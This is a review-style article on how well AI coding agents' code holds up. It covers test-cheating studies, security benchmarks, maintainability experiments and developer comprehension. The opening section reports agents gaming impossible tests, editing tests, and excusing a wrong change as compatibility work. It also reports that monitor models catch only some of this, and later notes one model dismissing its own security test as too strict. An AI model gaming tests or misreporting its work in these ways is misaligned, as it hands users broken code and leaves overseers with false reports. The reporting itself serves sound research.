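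These rates depend heavily on how the tasks are set up. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded instruction and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving agents a formal way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the ordinary tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from cheating in other ways.

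Every task was impossible to pass honestly, so these rates could be far higher than the rate of cheating on ordinary work. Cheating also doesn't explain most of the false passes in the earlier experiments. SWE-bench hides its tests, so the patches that Yu and colleagues rejected are more likely to be incomplete or mistaken than dishonest. The results matter more for everyday programming, where an agent can usually read and change a project's tests and some of those tests are wrong.

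*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted the passes that agents obtained by clearly breaking the rules on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. The rate generally rose with each generation of models until the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. However, the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to a project's past and future versions, where they might find the answer. The paper therefore treats the rise as a description of those runs rather than a property of the models.

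Training may be one cause. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of such exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. SpecBench itself covers larger programs, of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, and a less obvious failure, in which an agent builds each feature separately to pass its own tests without making the features work together. A search for tampering would miss this failure because the agent doesn't need to change any tests.

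Cheating by agents is also hard to detect. When Zhong and colleagues had language models read the records of successful cheating, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one SWE-bench case, the agent had excused a wrong change as necessary for compatibility with older software. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on such after-the-fact reading and calls current methods underdeveloped.

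### Newer models and work that is hard to score

Models have improved a great deal since the maintainers' experiment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update based on tests of publicly available models, added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude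 Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks.

How fast time horizons are growing is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

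The choice of check can matter even more for time horizons, which were also calculated from the maintainer experiment's data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes if passing the tests counted as success, but about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the patch. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench has few long tasks. Newer models' horizons might shrink less under review, since those models may write code that maintainers like better.

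METR's November update also covers work whose success is hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

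Reviewers of finished work still require more than passing the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including these two, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks were not pull requests to an established codebase, so they can't show how many of the newest models' patches a maintainer would merge.

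## Experiments on security

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to complete programs at points where a careless choice would introduce a well-known, high-risk weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code. Pearce's team checked the programs with static analysis and by reading them, but did not test whether they worked, so a program that did nothing useful could have counted as secure. The completions also averaged only about 20 lines, whereas agents now write whole components. The 40% figure is therefore mainly of historical interest.

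### Two hidden test suites for one program

Newer benchmarks run two hidden test suites on the same program. One suite checks that the program meets the task's requirements, and the other runs attacks against it. The main result is the joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which a program passes both suites.

To build such a task, researchers usually start from a real project with a known vulnerability and a published fix. They remove the vulnerable code and have an agent rewrite it from a description of what the code should do. They can check the tests by running them on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the original code. The functional suite should pass on both, and the security suite should fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

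A bad security test can still meet these conditions. While building the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that many existing tests only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. They wrote new tests that carry out the attack. They also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and dropped any task whose security tests this code passed.

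### What six agents secured

The benchmark contains 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records, and security experts modelled the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability gives three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding all or a large part of a project's source code. The median number of lines removed is 94, 480 and 2,480 respectively. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages and 24 types of weakness. Each agent had one attempt per task, with no internet access and no human help.

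| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works and is secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

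Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often but secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a low rate of code that was both working and secure, mostly because more of its code didn't work. Claude Fable 5 did best, but 297 of its 410 working programs were still vulnerable, so a user who relied on the functional tests would have accepted insecure code nearly three times out of four.

The last column counts the vulnerabilities that a model avoided in all three tasks. An agent that avoids a flaw when it writes one function often introduces the same flaw when it writes the whole file, or the reverse.

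Larger tasks were harder to complete but not consistently harder to secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on single functions to 30.7% on the largest tasks. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the rate fell for three of the six models, although they describe it as flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest fall, from 22.7% to 16.0%, mostly because of broken code. Its rate barely changed on the vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every task size.

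An agent writing a missing part of existing code may follow the surrounding structure and so reproduce the original flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment in which agents wrote web backends either alone or next to existing code. The existing code made the results less secure when it was insecure and more secure when it was secure. In a second set of tasks, in C and C++, all five agents, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. Those tasks only required that the project build and that the known attack fail, so they don't show whether the code worked as intended.

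### Which weaknesses the agents missed

One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to rebuild a service that runs the operating system's mount command, which attaches a disk or a network folder to the file system, using paths from stored settings. The specification described the command in full but left open how to start it. A program can pass the command to a shell as a single line of text, or pass it to the system as a list of separate arguments. A shell treats some characters as instructions, so with the single line, anyone who can change a stored path can add their own command. The list prevents this because no shell interprets the path. Four models used the list, and Claude Fable 5 noted in its work that this would prevent injected commands. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 used the single line. All six versions passed the functional tests.

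Agents avoided this kind of flaw in about 35% of attempts across the benchmark, and memory-safety flaws in 34%. The defence against memory-safety flaws is often a single check that a careful programmer writes anyway. In one image library, the code had to stop when a list was empty, and five of the six models wrote the loop that way without discussing the danger.

Agents did far worse when the defence depended on an unstated policy. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker should not be able to reach. They wrote working code that prevented this in only 3 of 126 attempts. For flaws that expose private information, the figure was 1 in 144.

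One of these information leaks came from nine lines of code that hold settings for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of the settings is a password. All six models followed the convention in the neighbouring code, which prints every setting, so the password appeared in reports that users publish. No model's working notes mentioned that the value was a password. According to the specification, this group of settings appears in the printed output, so a human programmer might well have made the same choice.

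Agents did not write more secure code when they took more steps. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and secured fewer. This comparison alone is weak evidence because models differ in many ways, but for most models, secure programs also took about as many steps as programs that worked but were vulnerable. Agents spend the extra steps getting the project to build and testing whether it does what was requested. Those tests don't cover the security flaw, which usually comes from a choice the agent made while writing the code. Security experts who audited 20 failures per model found that Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes did expose a security problem, but the model then dismissed the test as too strict.

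### Three other benchmarks

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. They ran four models in three agent frameworks, which let a model read files and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent completed the most tasks, 57.0%, but only 11.8% were also secure. In one case it wrote a password check for Django that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The correct version does otherwise unnecessary work in that situation to keep the response time constant. Without this delay, an attacker can learn which usernames exist by measuring response times.

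Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, traced memory flaws in C and C++ projects back to the change that introduced them. They gave agents the same assignment as the original developer, in the same version of the project. They also ran a static analyser and did not count a program as secure if the analyser raised any new warning. When they checked a sample of the flagged programs by hand, about half were harmless, so the standard is somewhat too strict.

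DualGauge, by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), gives agents only a written description and an empty folder. Of ten models used without an agent framework, GPT-5 did best, with a joint rate of 14.8% in Python and about 8% in C++ and JavaScript. With the same model, GPT-5.4, the Codex framework reached 24.3% in Python and the OpenHands framework 9.5%. More than half of OpenHands' actions were suited to an existing project, such as listing directories in an empty folder.

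| Benchmark | Tasks | System with the best joint rate | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450, seven languages | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| SusVibes | 186, Python | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105, C and C++ | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
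| DualGauge | 307, Python results | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 24.3% | 52% |

Three of the joint rates are almost the same, but for different reasons. Claude Fable 5 nearly always produced working code, but the code was usually vulnerable. In SecureVibeBench and DualGauge, about half the working code was secure, and the joint rate is low mainly because much of the code failed its functional tests. Many of the DualGauge failures are fairly trivial. Patir and colleagues examined 15 and found that 14 had the wrong output format or interface, which the description had left vague.

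The benchmarks also test different weaknesses. SecureVibeBench covers only memory flaws, which agents avoid relatively well, while the Last Secure Code Benchmark includes the unstated policies that they almost always miss. Its designers also favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. The criteria for a pass vary too. In DualGauge, a small language model, GPT-5 nano, decides from a record of the program's behaviour whether an attack succeeded, and a program passes only if it withstands every attack for its task. GPT-5's Python programs withstood 73% of the individual attacks, but withstood all of them on only 35% of tasks. Most of the failures that Patir and colleagues examined involved an incomplete defence, such as a filter that blocked only some dangerous inputs.

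These differences make it risky to infer progress by comparing results from different benchmarks. Kadam ran SusVibes again with current models and found that the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet earlier. Security may still have improved, because stronger models complete more of the tasks, and Kadam found that security improved with general ability across thirteen models.

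### Would a human have done better?

The researchers in these experiments chose tasks where a dangerous mistake was possible and where, in most cases, a human had already made it. Much ordinary code never handles input from untrusted users, so the results do not show that three quarters of all AI-written software is vulnerable. Estimating the rate for software in general requires sampling ordinary work, which is the aim of the studies of live repositories discussed later.

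The same selection makes it hard to compare agents with people. In a task built from a real vulnerability, the original programmer's code fails the security tests by definition. An agent that writes secure code for a quarter of the tasks does better than those programmers, but only because the researchers chose tasks where the programmers had made mistakes. A fair comparison would give the same specifications to other programmers, and none of the four benchmarks includes one.

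SecureVibeBench comes closest to a direct comparison with humans, since its agents work where the humans did. On the type of memory overflow that makes up nearly half its tasks, agents wrote working code that repeated the human's flaw in only about 10% of attempts, but many attempts did not work. The static analyser flagged new risks in 4.9% of the agents' programs, or 2.6% after Chen and colleagues excluded warnings that the human's version also raised.

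An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Kadam reviews, compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study tested an early assistant, so its most relevant finding now is the overconfidence, which better models would not necessarily eliminate.

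Some details of the Last Secure Code Benchmark may have pushed its scores down. A language model wrote the specifications while looking at the vulnerable code. The same model, after being shown the fix, and five experts then removed clauses that required the flaw. The specifications could still have a subtler bias towards the original design. The experts who audited the failures also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the flaw. Having seen a project in training hurts a model in this respect, although it helps on SWE-bench. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

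The joint rates could also overstate how much of the code is secure, because a security suite usually targets one known flaw and a program that passes may have others.

### Asking for secure code

Most of the specifications never mention security, which may be realistic but leaves open whether agents can't write secure code or just don't unless asked. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking them to make the program secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities.

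| Model | Joint rate without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working code changed by about three percentage points at most. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore avoid many of the flaws it had left in, and a user could nearly double its joint rate by adding one sentence to the prompt. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* similarly reports that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved new backends written by all three agents tested.

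More than half the tasks still failed. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be true of some flaws, but the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or request forgery. To avoid those flaws, the agent has to work out which data is private or which addresses are off limits, and a general request for security doesn't specify either.

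Zhao and colleagues found much smaller gains. In their main experiment, the agents already had a general reminder to consider security. When they had Claude 4 Sonnet name the likely types of weakness before writing the code, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When they told it the exact type of weakness, its joint rate was 15.1% and its functional rate was 55.4%. The gains in the joint rate amount to about five or six programs out of 186, which could easily be chance. The model is also older than those Wu and colleagues tested, so newer ones may make better use of such hints.

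The evidence for another remedy, having an agent review its own work, is poor. Patir and colleagues found that agents without access to the real tests wrote their own and stopped once those passed, so they had no reason to revise a partial defence that passed. Kadam compared self-review, and review by a second agent, with the simpler method of generating several programs and keeping the one that a static analyser ranked best. When every method could make the same number of calls to the model, the simpler method matched or beat both kinds of review in nearly all comparisons, including those on two security benchmarks. Repeatedly correcting a program until the analyser gave no more warnings reduced the number of warnings further but, as Goodhart's law would predict, did not beat the simpler method on the security benchmarks.

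A different model might make a better reviewer. Wu and colleagues counted 198 tasks (44%) that at least one of the six models had secured, compared with 113 for the best single model. But that count relies on hindsight, and a real reviewer would have to recognise which program was secure. No model secured the remaining 252 tasks.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a project devoted entirely to security. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs. SecureVibeBench also draws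 tasks from OSS-Fuzz.

OSS-Fuzz tests each library with small programs that pass an input to one part of it. The project turned these tests into formal statements that the program survives every input up to a certain size. Claude then had to prove each statement, and Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, verified each step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

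When a program has a bug, the proof fails. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. So some of the proofs cover a repaired library and don't protect people who run the old version.

The proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They do not cover library code that the test programs never reach, and they hold only within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Because the proofs apply to compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct,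 but the same library compiled for x86 needs a separate proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports an x86 proof for a complete Linux process and describes x86 as notably harder to model.

These results are consistent with the benchmarks because the tasks were different. In the benchmarks, agents wrote new code and had to guess which dangers mattered. In this experiment, Claude worked on existing code, with an explicit statement of what must never happen and a checker that rejected every faulty argument. The property was mostly memory safety, and memory errors are the weakness that agents already avoid most often. The theorem doesn't rule out other flaws, such as a library printing a user's password.

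Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, likewise warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For crashes, the existing tests supplied most of the statement to prove, because almost nobody wants a program to crash. For the password in syft, no such statement exists, so someone first has to specify that this setting is secret and where it must never appear. A programmer who had thought of that would probably have written the code correctly.

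## Experiments on maintainability

Poor maintainability causes no problems until someone has to change the program. When the maintainers in the SWE-bench experiment rejected working patches because of their quality, they were predicting such problems, but nobody checked whether they occurred. To test a prediction like this, an experimenter has to have someone modify the code later. The same task must also be done on other code for comparison, since a failure might only mean that the task was hard.

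An agent's code can make later work harder through code debt and inherited test failures. Code debt is working code that is hard to build on, for example because it handles only the cases its tests check. An inherited test failure is a test from an earlier task that already fails in the code the next author receives. The remedy for code debt is better-written code, while the remedy for inherited failures is to catch mistakes before anyone builds on them.

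### One task, two versions of the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two. The researchers take a task from SWE-bench or a similar benchmark and delete the code inside the functions it concerns, leaving only their names and parameters. An agent rewrites the functions from a description of what they should do. The new functions must pass every test that the original code passed, without already fixing the issue in the benchmark. The agent then tries to fix that issue twice, once starting from its own functions and once from the human-written ones.

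The table shows the agent's success rate on agent-written functions minus its rate on human-written ones, in percentage points. It covers only the tasks on which all four models produced usable functions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
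| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was 34 tasks out of 259, but GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on FeatBench was only two tasks. Each agent had one attempt per version, so chance affects all these figures.

The full set of about 2,500 pairs is more informative. In 454 of them, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded with the human-written function in 292 of these cases and with the agent-written one in 162. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Across all the pairs, the agent's success rate was about five percentage points lower when it built on agent-written code.

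Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the 292 cases from the 162. Standard measures of the complexity and length of the agent's functions made almost no difference. But when those functions treated invalid input or errors differently from the human versions, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. A language model classified which functions differed in this way, and a human check agreed in 48 of 50 cases. The odds also rose when the agent wrote more new code for the later task on top of its own functions than on top of the human ones.

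One example comes from a C program that moves data between servers. When a move failed, the human-written function returned zero so the calling code could react. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and continued. No existing test covered this case, but a test for the later task did, and that test failed.

Differences like this one explain only some of the gap. A language model examined 262 cases in which only the human version had led to success and the agent's functions behaved differently. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 of them. Many of the other failures may not have been caused by the code. In 162 pairs, only the agent's version led to success, so luck could account for a similar number of the 292 pairs in which only the human version did.

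### Agents working on their own history

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents over three changes instead of two. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each consisting of three real developer changes in their original order. An agent makes the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that the code still passed the tests for earlier changes, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is responsible.

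Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own work, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because on the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. When success also required all the earlier tests to pass, the gap was 14.0 points (33.6% versus 19.6%).

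An episode from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes to files, shows how a failure spreads. The first task was to add a helper that accepts such a list as a string of text. The developers and the agent each needed one main line:

```
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent
```

`StringIO` makes the text behave like an open file, so each line keeps its newline character, while `splitlines` removes it. The agent's helper used `splitlines` and therefore failed its hidden tests, but the code stayed in place. The second task was to make the library's main constructor accept strings too. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read the earlier helper, copied `splitlines` into the constructor and failed again for the same reason.

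Failures of this kind account for most of the drop in performance when agents build on their own code. In 68% of later tasks that started from the agent's own code, that code already failed earlier tests. Agents finished 1.9% of those tasks with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when they started the same tasks from the developers' code. Some of that gap follows from the definition of success, since an old failure counts against the new task until someone repairs it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often.

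The result changed when Pan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the agent's earlier work had passed all its tests. They also removed the few tasks that the earlier work had already solved, which left 619 pairs. Agents fully succeeded on 57.0% of these when starting from their own code and on 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference of 2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

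The 68% is not an estimate of how often agents leave broken code in real projects. Even the best combination solved only 53% of the first tasks, and the experiment carried every failure forward, whereas a maintainer would normally send a failed change back. In more than a quarter of the 68%, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task, so the failure was a feature that did not exist yet. Real projects also tend to keep the tests for earlier work in the codebase, where an agent can run them. SWE-Maintain hid them, which partly explains why agents rarely repaired what they had broken.

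### Worse code, or mistakes that nobody caught?

The results of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain appear to conflict. CodeThread includes an agent's functions only if they pass all the existing tests, so no inherited test failures remain, and it still finds a loss of maintainability. In SWE-Maintain, the loss disappears under what looks like the same condition.

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain differ less in their results than in their conclusions. If the pairs in CodeThread were independent, the average drop in success would lie between roughly 3.5 and 7 points. In the 619 pairs from SWE-Maintain, agents solved the new task itself 1.1 points less often when they started from their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points less to 1.6 points more. A small drop would fit both experiments, but a drop of five points or more would not fit SWE-Maintain.

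Differences in design could explain the rest. In CodeThread, the later task depends on the functions that the agent rewrote. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones, and 78 change none of the same files, so debt in the agent's code would often go undetected. The changes are also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, whereas CodeThread replaces whole functions, often in much larger projects. The 619 pairs also come from the easier episodes, because pairs were included only if agents got the earlier tasks right. If code debt builds up mainly in difficult work, this selection would hide it.

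CodeThread may be biased too. Its human-written functions are the ones published with the benchmark, and OpenAI found that several models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. If a model has memorized a fix, applying that fix may be easier in the original human-written code.

The most important difference is in what the tests cover. SWE-Maintain tests each change for the behaviour that its instructions request. CodeThread relies on whatever tests a project already had, and in that example these did not check what happens when a move between servers fails. The agent's function was wrong but passed the tests, and it was arguably not hard to maintain. With a test for that case, it would have counted as an inherited failure instead of code debt. Some of the debt that CodeThread measures is therefore probably untested incorrect behaviour.

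Some real code debt remains, as an example in SWE-Maintain shows. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined the name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But later code relied on the developers' definition, so on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version, in code unrelated to what the agent had been asked to do.

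In SWE-Maintain, as in CodeThread, the complexity and size of an agent's earlier change did not predict whether it would make an agent fail the next task, although simpler changes were somewhat more likely to help. These results are a reason to be cautious about studies of live projects that treat rising complexity as harmful in itself. However, they apply only to agents, which may cope with convoluted code better than people do.

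People still do most of the maintenance on AI-written code. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that people made the large majority of changes to AI-written files in 100 popular projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) puts the human share of such changes at 87.7%. In both maintainability experiments, however, the later author was an agent, and in SWE-Maintain the same system always wrote both the earlier and later code.

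The experiments are also small in other ways. Half the projects in SWE-Maintain have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and three changes are very few in the life of a program. If the effect keeps growing as it did between the second and third changes, longer sequences would give worse results. Newer or stronger models might do better, because a model that gets more of the early tasks right will pass on fewer failures. CodeThread's models came out between August 2025 and February 2026, and SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which is its maker's strongest.

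### People extending other people's code

The best experiment with human maintainers predates coding agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 experiment in which participants wrote 76 solutions for a new feature in a Java web application that searches recipes, 39 with an AI assistant (most often GitHub Copilot) and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned each of a new group of participants one of these solutions to extend without AI help, and 75 of them finished. Across both phases, 95% of the participants were professional developers.

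Developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The finished programs scored almost the same on CodeHealth, an automatic measure of code quality from 1 to 10, with 8.49 for the AI-assisted group and 8.44 for the other. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that makes this measure, but the completion times don't depend on CodeHealth.

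This is weak evidence that AI assistance does no harm. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of the times are therefore their own estimates. Two-thirds of the people assigned to extend a solution never submitted a working one. Many of them never started, but some may have given up because the code they received was hard to work with.

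The groups that wrote the original code also differed. Borg and colleagues let people work as they preferred, and the AI group included more Java beginners. If beginners write code that is harder to extend, the assistants may have helped more than the comparison shows. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase. The result therefore resembles the one for the 619 pairs in SWE-Maintain. In both cases, the later author started from AI-written or AI-assisted code that had passed its tests, and the researchers detected no disadvantage.

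An agent can now write nearly all of a feature, which was rare in 2024. Four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. Two of those four had the highest CodeHealth scores of all participants, but the score is averaged over the code, so it doesn't measure how much code the next person has to read.

### What authors understand of their own code

Maintainable code can still cause trouble if the person responsible for it doesn't know how it works. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

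The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is conventionally considered a large effect. When everyone had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent group did slightly better, but only because it started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who reviewed the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them unread, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. Only seven students did this, and they tended to know more about web programming beforehand.

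*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understood code by hiding faults in short Java methods. Each of 35 participants wrote one method alone and one with an AI chat, then searched for faults in both and in a third method they had never seen.

| Code being searched | Faults found | Time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
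| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People who had written code with AI knew it less well than if they had written it alone, but much better than a stranger would. The difference between writing with AI and writing alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by other researchers that found no major difference in comprehension. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described being done once the tests passed.

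AI saved much more time than it added in this experiment. Writing a method took about 25 minutes alone and 15 with AI, while searching the AI-assisted method for faults took only half a minute longer. But each task was a single method, and participants searched it in the same session they wrote it in. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. Nobody in either experiment had to return months later to a large system that an agent had written.

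## Observation of real projects, and what developers report

Open-source projects keep a record of every change, often for years, so researchers can follow AI-written code for much longer than any of these experiments lasted. But nobody assigns AI tools to real projects at random, so teams that adopt an agent may already have been growing faster, or working less carefully, than teams that don't.

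### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers usually deal with this by using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a static analyser gives an average of 100 warnings per project just before a group of projects adopts an AI tool, and 140 six months later. Some of the 40 extra warnings would have appeared anyway, because projects grow. To estimate how many, researchers look at similar projects that did not adopt the tool. If warnings there rose from 100 to 110 over the same months, the estimated effect of the tool is 40 − 10 = 30 warnings. Most of the studies below use ratios instead, which suit projects of very different sizes. Here the ratio is 1.40/1.10 ≈ 1.27, an estimated rise of 27%.

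The two groups don't have to start at the same level, because the calculation uses only the changes. The method does assume parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, the adopters would have changed as much as the others did. Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without it. If they were about to begin a major new version and would have reached 125 warnings without AI, the true effect is 15, half the estimate. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have changed at the same time as the tool.

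### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor users can store instructions for the agent in a file alongside the code, so the date of that file shows roughly when a project adopted Cursor. The researchers found 806 projects on GitHub with such a file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such file but used the same programming languages and had a similar history of activity.

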